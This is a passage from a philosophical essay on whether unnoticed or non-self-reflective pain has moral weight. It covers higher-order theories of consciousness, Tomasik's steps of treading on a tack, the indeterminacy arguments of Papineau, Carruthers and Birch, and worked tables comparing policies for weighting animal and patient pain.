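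There are two reasons not to draw moral conclusions from this too quickly. First, Lee mainly discusses how deep a natural division consciousness marks, which he measures by how much consciousness explains. He admits that people may mean something else when they call consciousness significant. A hormone can explain much of an animal's behaviour without mattering for its own sake. Second, Lee links his question to ethics by suggesting that the usual reason for thinking an unconscious imitation of pain isn't bad is that it differs so much in nature from real pain. If that difference is small, this reason disappears, but there might be another reason for the moral difference.

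The argument also applies only to states that play a role like that of consciousness. It doesn't apply to a signal that changes a footballer's stride for five seconds and does little else. It might apply to a fish's injury, depending on how much of the fish's behaviour the injury controls.

### What a defender must still explain

The remaining accusation is that higher-order theorists favor self-reflection arbitrarily, and Lee's argument shows how this is connected with dualism. A dualist who thinks that self-reflection brings a new basic property into the world has some reason to give that change enormous moral importance, but a materialist who gives it the same importance needs a different reason. Tomasik is wrong to say that higher-order theorists are dualists, but he is right to suspect that some of them attach a moral importance to self-reflection that dualism would make easier to justify.

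To supply the missing reason, a defender has to explain what self-representation changes for the creature that has it, and why a state that already controls the creature's attention and plans would be harmless without it. The defender also has to extend this explanation to the aliens that never represent their own states, or give a reason to disregard them. Showing that self-representation is a distinctive process isn't enough, because digestion is also distinctive and gives nobody moral status. Nor is it enough to show that self-representation explains why people say they are conscious.

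The alternative is to admit that the preference has no further justification. Tomasik doesn't think consciousness is an objective thing with a nature of its own, so he allows that someone could legitimately add conditions to a higher-order theory just because she wants to. Muehlhauser's forecasts of his own values aren't claims about objective moral facts either. On this view, someone who cares only about noticed pain isn't making a mistake if she would still feel the same after learning how the brain produces it, but her preference gives others no reason to stop caring about unnoticed pain.

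## Whether a difference of degree can mark a moral boundary

Tomasik's account of treading on a tack has 24 steps. In the first, you hear about Eritrea and realize you don't know where it is. You then buy a world map, drop a tack while hanging it, and step on the tack three days later. Damage detectors in your foot fire, and neurons relay the signal to your brain, where it arrives at step 12. Theorists disagree about which later step contains the first conscious pain.

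| Step | What happens | Who might place the first conscious pain here |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Sensory networks turn the signals into an assessment of "damage" | None of the theorists Tomasik lists |
| 14 | The assessment spreads through much of the brain | Global workspace theorists |
| 15 | The brain combines it with representations of the foot and of you, and you realize that your foot hurts | Higher-order theorists |
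| 17 | You shout "Ouch, my foot!" | Someone who thinks feeling requires speech |
| 23–24 | You remove the tack and decide never to use tacks again | An economist who looks only at choices |

Theorists who emphasize feedback within the cortex would probably choose step 14 or 15. As Tomasik notes, the exact step rarely matters for a healthy adult, who goes through all of them. It matters for fetuses, some patients with brain damage, animals and machines, because they may go through only some of the steps.

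Step 15 is also less clearly higher-order than the table suggests, because a representation of damage to your own foot is still about your body. The steps don't form a single sequence either. While you are working out what to shout, your brain is storing a memory, learning to avoid what led to the injury, planning how to remove the tack and triggering the release of stress hormones.

Tomasik concludes that no single step is special. Even broadcasting comes in degrees, since a signal might reach the whole brain, half of it or only a few neighbouring groups of cells, and a single neuron also passes its result on to others. He therefore prefers to spread moral weight over the whole process, with most of it around steps 14 and 15. He accepts that this may commit him to caring a tiny bit about the damage detectors in the foot.

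### Vague, unknown and absent boundaries

A difference of degree can mark a moral boundary if the two ends of the scale differ in something that matters, such as how much harm a blow does. A friendly tap on the shoulder and a violent punch can differ only in force. Nobody can say exactly how much force turns one into the other, but only the punch is wrong.

People who say there is no sharp line between conscious and unconscious processing may mean different things. The boundary may be vague, as it is with baldness, where some men are clearly bald, others clearly are not, and a few are borderline. Or there may be an exact boundary that nobody can find. For example, pain might become conscious when a signal reaches exactly 40 per cent of the cortex, though no experiment could show this. Or there may be no boundary at all, because everything in the nervous system is conscious to some degree,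 as every object has some mass. Tomasik's curve fits this last possibility best.

If the boundary is vague, people can still rely on the clear cases when making moral judgments. If it is unknown, they have reason to be careful with cases near where they think it lies. If there is no boundary, it is more useful to ask how conscious a creature is than whether it is conscious.

It can be hard to tell which situation one is in. In *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, Chin (2015) describes octopuses as borderline conscious, meaning that they are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. This leaves open why they are borderline. Philosophers explain vagueness by saying that speakers have not decided exactly where a word applies, that its boundaries shift with context, that an exact boundary exists but cannot be discovered, or that the world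 itself is indeterminate. Chin also notes that nobody expects science to discover how few hairs make a man bald, but most people expect it to discover whether an octopus feels anything.

### Is every brain state a little conscious?

In a passage from *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* that Tomasik quotes, LeDoux and Brown (2017) consider a much weaker notion of awareness than their own theory requires. On this notion, having a state is enough to be aware of it. They object that this kind of awareness seems to accompany every state of the brain, so if it were enough for consciousness, every brain state would be conscious.

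Tomasik accepts this consequence, as he does when Carruthers raises a similar worry about implicit higher-order content. He describes someone alarmed by a shadowy figure in the dark. Before her brain judges "I'm feeling afraid," which is when one might say her fear becomes conscious, an earlier system has already detected danger and alerted the rest of the brain. Tomasik counts that earlier detection as a judgment of a sort. He says the same, in a very simple way, of a single neuron's signal that something is damaging the skin. He finds no principled point at which judgments begin.

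In his series, however, only "I'm feeling afraid" is about a mental state. That is a difference in kind even if the brain produces it gradually, though it might not matter morally.

LeDoux and Brown also have evidence for distinguishing between conscious and unconscious processing. Threatening images that people say they did not see can activate the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, and produce bodily reactions, even though they report no fear. Damage to the amygdala disrupts bodily reactions to threats, but patients can still report feeling afraid. Tomasik can accept all of this, because a missing report leaves open whether the amygdala's activity felt like anything.

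The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that every brain state is slightly conscious. Baldness has no sharp boundary, but a man with a full head of hair isn't slightly bald. Tomasik needs a further reason to attribute some consciousness to even the simplest systems, and his reason is that they do simpler versions of what the whole brain does. Whether that is enough depends on whether consciousness is more like mass, which even very small objects have, or more like baldness, which can be entirely absent.

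If he is right, the moral question is almost entirely how much each state counts. He imagines a program with a variable for its level of pain, which prints "Ouch, make it stop!" every second until someone sets the variable below 5. He thinks setting it to an enormous number would not be very bad, because the program does so little in response. He measures the seriousness of pain partly by how sophisticated a system's reactions are, so a damage detector in the foot would count for very little.

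### When a word fits more than one property

Papineau argues in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* that even a complete neuroscience would leave part of the question open. To find out what pain is, researchers look for a physical property that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they deny it. This excludes many candidates, such as activity that occurs only in stabbing pains, which is not necessary for pain, and activity that also occurs in sensations of heat, which is not sufficient. But more than one candidate will always remain, because some properties occur together in all normal humans. Two such properties might be a particular physical process in human neurons and the structure of causes and effects it produces, which a different material could also produce.

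He imagines a silicon double of a human being that has the same structure but not the same physical process. If someone pricks it with a pin, it says that it is in pain. This isn't evidence that it feels pain, because its structure guarantees that it will say so whether or not it feels anything. Researchers can rely on what other humans say because other humans share the physical process as well as the structure.

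Papineau thinks the concept of pain is too vague to pick out one of the two properties, so he doesn't think there is a hidden fact here that science cannot reach. He compares it to an Arctic people's word for whale oil after the arrival of a petroleum product that looked and worked just like it. The word applied to the new product if it meant anything with the right appearance and uses, but not if it meant a substance from whales. People's earlier use of the word didn't settle which it meant. This kind of vagueness differs from that of baldness because it concerns which property the word refers to, rather than where to divide a single scale.

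Papineau makes the same claim about the general concept of consciousness, and mentions higher-order thought and lower-order attention as another pair that science cannot choose between. This bears on the moral boundary. A person who reports a pain has normally both attended to it and represented herself as having it, so her report doesn't show which of the two makes the pain conscious. A pig might attend to a wound without representing its own pain. If Papineau is right, there may be no fact about whether the pig's pain is conscious.

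This pair is less secure than the one involving the silicon double, because attention and higher-order thought are different processes and researchers might find people who have one without the other. But reporting an experience requires a judgment about one's own state, so it would still be hard to find someone who reported an experience without any higher-order representation of it.

Papineau says that the double's condition is definite, and that the vagueness lies in whether it is similar enough to human experience for the word "pain" to apply. He is responding to the intuition many readers will have that the double must either feel something or not, whatever anyone means by "pain". His response is useful for ethics because, if the double's condition is definite, people can still ask whether it is bad for the double, even if they can't settle what to call it.

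Chin suggests that scientists could resolve such cases by stipulation. Biologists use "species" for different groupings depending on the question they are studying, and scientists who study consciousness could likewise choose the property that best suits their research. This may be reasonable in a laboratory, but it can't settle what people owe to a pig, because the pig's condition stays the same whichever definition scientists choose.

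According to Birch (2022), Carruthers, who had earlier denied that most animals have conscious pains, reached a related conclusion in a 2019 book. He now holds that there is no fact of the matter about whether a non-human animal's mental state is conscious. He compares the concept of consciousness to the phrase "that sort of neighbourhood". Suppose a woman applies the phrase to districts with little poverty and few guns, which always go together in her country. To find out which feature she means, we could show her foreign districts with only one of them and ask whether the phrase applies. People likewise form the concept of consciousness by picking out their own experiences and thinking "that sort of thing". But nobody can have a fish's mental state and see whether the concept seems to apply, and Carruthers thinks there is no fact about what anyone would judge if they could.

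Nicholas Shea suggests another way to settle what the phrase means. Suppose the woman correctly predicts that litter will soon disappear from that sort of neighbourhood, and the lack of poverty explains why she is right. This is a reason to think the phrase refers to poverty and not to guns. Birch thinks this method may help with Carruthers's main worry about how closely an animal's global workspace must resemble a human one. Perhaps some features of the workspace explain why people remember and imagine what they have consciously experienced, and the rest are irrelevant. The method helps less with the choice between a function and the neurons that carry it out, because each explains the same successes at its own level. Carruthers's conclusion is therefore easier to resist than Papineau's.

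### Do the theorists disagree only about words?

In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Christopher Devlin Brown and David Papineau argue that such indeterminacy is common. When physicists found that heat was not a fluid, they stopped believing in caloric, the fluid they had taken it to be, but astronomers who found that stars were not fixed to celestial spheres kept believing in stars. Either group could have made the opposite choice without getting any facts wrong. Brown and Papineau think illusionists and physicalists who accept that consciousness exists face a similar choice, because both believe that everything is physical and differ only over whether to keep the word "conscious".

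Joseph Gottlieb once made a similar claim about first-order and higher-order theorists. Both sides say that a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, but he thought they understood this phrase differently. Higher-order theorists took it to mean that the state seems some way to the person, and first-order theorists that the person feels some way by being in it. He distinguished two statements:

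- A state seems some way to a person only if she is aware of the state.
- A person feels some way by being in a state only if she is aware of the state.

He argued that both sides would accept the first statement and reject the second. If so, they agreed about the facts but used the same phrase for different things.

In *Reply to Commentators*, Gottlieb withdraws the claim because he now thinks a higher-order theorist can accept the second statement. David Rosenthal holds that unconscious perceptions have qualities, such as a mental counterpart of redness, and calls this "thin phenomenality". Gottlieb had mistakenly inferred that, on Rosenthal's view, a person feels something by having such a perception. But Rosenthal can say that the quality only determines what the perception would be like if it were conscious. Michael Tye's first-order theory similarly allows an unconscious perception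 to represent an apple as green without the perceiver feeling anything.

The correction shows that the two sides disagree about whether the player with the sprained ankle felt anything before he became aware of the early signals. A higher-order theorist would say that he felt nothing until then, and a first-order theorist could say that he might have. Both could agree that the signals already had whatever qualities distinguish a sprain from a burn. Their disagreement is about more than word choice, but it doesn't refute Papineau, because two people can use a word in the same way and still disagree about a case that its meaning doesn't settle.

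In *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, Gough (2024) proposes that moral facts help to determine which beings are conscious. Researchers who disagree about fish pain largely agree on how fish behave. Injured fish avoid further damage, respond to painkillers and may give something up to get them. The researchers disagree mainly about how closely a fish must resemble a human to count as being in pain. Gough thinks moral considerations make sense of the criteria researchers choose. For instance, giving something up for a painkiller does not help the fish avoid damage, but it suggests that the fish is in a bad state.

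If this is right, nobody can first discover which animals are conscious and then work out from that alone which of them matter, because deciding which are conscious would already depend on moral judgments. A higher-order theorist who excluded fish would have to defend that choice morally as well as scientifically.

### Animals with indeterminate status

Birch works out what indeterminacy would mean for the treatment of animals. He assumes only that if a being consciously experiences what promotes or frustrates its interests, those interests deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but has no conscious experience. He leaves open whether the second being's interests count at all.

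He combines this with a popular form of materialism, which holds that consciousness is physical but that nobody could deduce its presence from a physical description alone. Supporters compare this to the discovery that water is H2O. Like Papineau, he thinks at least two candidates for what consciousness is will remain, even if science advances as far as anyone could hope. One is a function, such as entry into a global workspace. The other is the set of neurons that carries out this function in humans. These neurons probably depend on the neocortex, which only mammals have, while birds, fish and octopuses may carry out the same function with different structures.

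In one experiment that Birch cites, pygmy octopuses groomed the spot where a researcher had injected them with acid, and stopped when they received a local anaesthetic. They also came to prefer the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic. This suggests that the injury had negative valence. But if it is indeterminate whether consciousness is the function or the neurons that perform it, there may be no fact about whether an octopus consciously feels the injury, and therefore no fact about whether its interests deserve the higher priority.

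Birch contrasts the indeterminacy between function and neurons with ordinary vagueness, which he regards as mild. The neocortex evolved gradually, so some extinct animals were probably borderline cases, but every living mammal clearly has one. A vague boundary with few living creatures near it would cause little practical trouble. The indeterminacy between function and neurons could affect all birds, reptiles, fish, octopuses and insects, and perhaps some future machines.

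Adopting a higher-order theory would not avoid the problem, because one of the possible functions Birch lists is being the object of a higher-order thought. If a crow had such thoughts but used different neurons for them than humans do, it would have the function without the human mechanism.

Birch considers four rules a rescuer might follow if she can free only one of two trapped animals, a dog or a crow, and the crow's consciousness is indeterminate.

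1. She may treat the crow as conscious or as unconscious, provided that she is consistent afterwards. But one arbitrary decision would then govern how she treats a huge range of animals for the rest of her life.
2. She must treat the crow exactly as if it were conscious whenever it might suffer. This ignores the plausible idea that a clear obligation to the dog should come before an indeterminate one to the crow.
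3. She must treat the crow as if it were conscious, but the dog's interests always come first.
4. She must treat the crow as if it were conscious, but give the dog's interests more weight. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much more.

The third and fourth rules favour the dog because its brain works like a human brain. Birch illustrates why this is troubling by imagining a species of bird that evolves a humanlike capacity for ethics. The birds form a concept of consciousness from their own experiences, and it is indeterminate whether the concept refers to the shared function or to the neurons of birds. By the same reasoning, they could give humans lower priority than birds. The first rule would even allow them to treat humans as unconscious.

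Birch does not take these unwelcome consequences as evidence that materialism is false, since a true theory can have them. One response is to stop relying on the word "conscious" and ask directly whether the function or the neurons should matter. The bird example gives good reason to favour the function, because it seems arbitrary for either species to privilege its own neurons. But this response gives up an idea Birch considers very plausible, that consciousness itself warrants the higher priority. It also leaves the dispute over higher-order thought unresolved, because someone still has to decide which function matters.

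### Three policies and a worked comparison

People have to decide how to treat animals and patients before anyone settles these questions. They could set a threshold and give no weight to pains without a higher-order representation. They could give a pain more weight the more its subject models its own states. Or they could average the weights the theories imply, according to how likely they think each theory is to be true.

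Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two measures. The first would spare one awake patient an hour of pain he would notice. The second would provide better mattresses for 1,000 sleeping patients, sparing each an hour of damage signals from a badly placed joint. Those signals would wake nobody and leave no soreness or other effects. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

If the noticed pain counts as 1 and the signals of each of the 1,000 sleepers count as *w*, the mattresses do more good when *w* is greater than 0.001.

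| Policy and assumptions | Weight per sleeper | Total for 1,000 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: unnoticed signals don't count | 0 | 0 | The waking patient |
| Weight equals a self-modelling score of 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | The mattresses |
| Weight equals the square of that score | 0.0001 | 0.1 | The waking patient |
| 10% credence that the signals count for 0.05, otherwise 0 | 0.005 | 5 | The mattresses |
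| 1% credence in the same view | 0.0005 | 0.5 | The waking patient |

Two people who agree that moral weight should rise with self-modelling can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how it should rise. The number of sleepers also matters. With a million of them, every policy in the table except the threshold favours the mattresses, even at a credence of 1 per cent.

The main objection to a threshold is that it can make a tiny physical difference matter enormously. Tomasik imagines removing the connections between damage-signalling neurons and the rest of the brain one by one. With a sharp threshold, the loss of a single connection could reduce the weight of a pain from 1 to 0. A defender can make the threshold vague and treat the cases near it cautiously. But if the sleepers were clearly below the threshold, they would still count for nothing, however many there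 were. This is correct if the higher-order theory and the moral premise are both true. If either is false, the policy may ignore a great deal of suffering, and it makes no allowance for that possibility.

If moral weight rises with self-modelling, the worst pains may count for too little, because agony can leave its victim unable to reflect on anything. Suppose a patient has an ache of intensity 4 and is fully aware of having it, so the ache gets a self-modelling score of 1. A much worse pain has an intensity of 10 but overwhelms her, so the score falls to 0.3. Multiplying intensity by score gives 4 for the ache and 3 for the agony, but it is very hard to believe that the agony matters less. The score could instead measure what she is capable of when she is calm. But the footballer had that capacity throughout the match, so his unnoticed signals would get the same score as the pain he noticed.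 Tomasik treats self-reflection as one important consideration among many, so he doesn't rely on it alone, but he needs some way to weigh the others.

Averaging across theories allows for error, but it assumes there is a fact to be uncertain about. If Papineau is right, sometimes there is no such fact. Birch discusses treating indeterminacy like uncertainty. His fourth rule could use similar arithmetic, but the multiplier would then represent a decision about how much to care, not an estimate of the truth.

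A more serious objection is that the average can depend on which value is held fixed. Suppose someone can prevent either one noticed pain or a hundred unnoticed signals. She gives equal credence to the view that a noticed pain is as bad as 1,000 signals and the view that it is as bad as 10. If she counts the noticed pain as 1 on both views, each signal has an average weight of (0.001 + 0.1) / 2, or about 0.05. The hundred signals then count for about 5, so she should prevent them. If, with the same credences, she instead counts each signal as 1 on both views, the noticed pain has an average weight of (1,000 + 10) / 2, or 505. The signals count for only 100, so she should prevent the noticed pain. It seems natural to hold the value of a noticed human pain fixed, because people know from experience how bad it is. But a higher-order theorist and a first-order theorist may disagree about what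 makes even that pain bad, so it isn't obvious that its value should be the same on both views.
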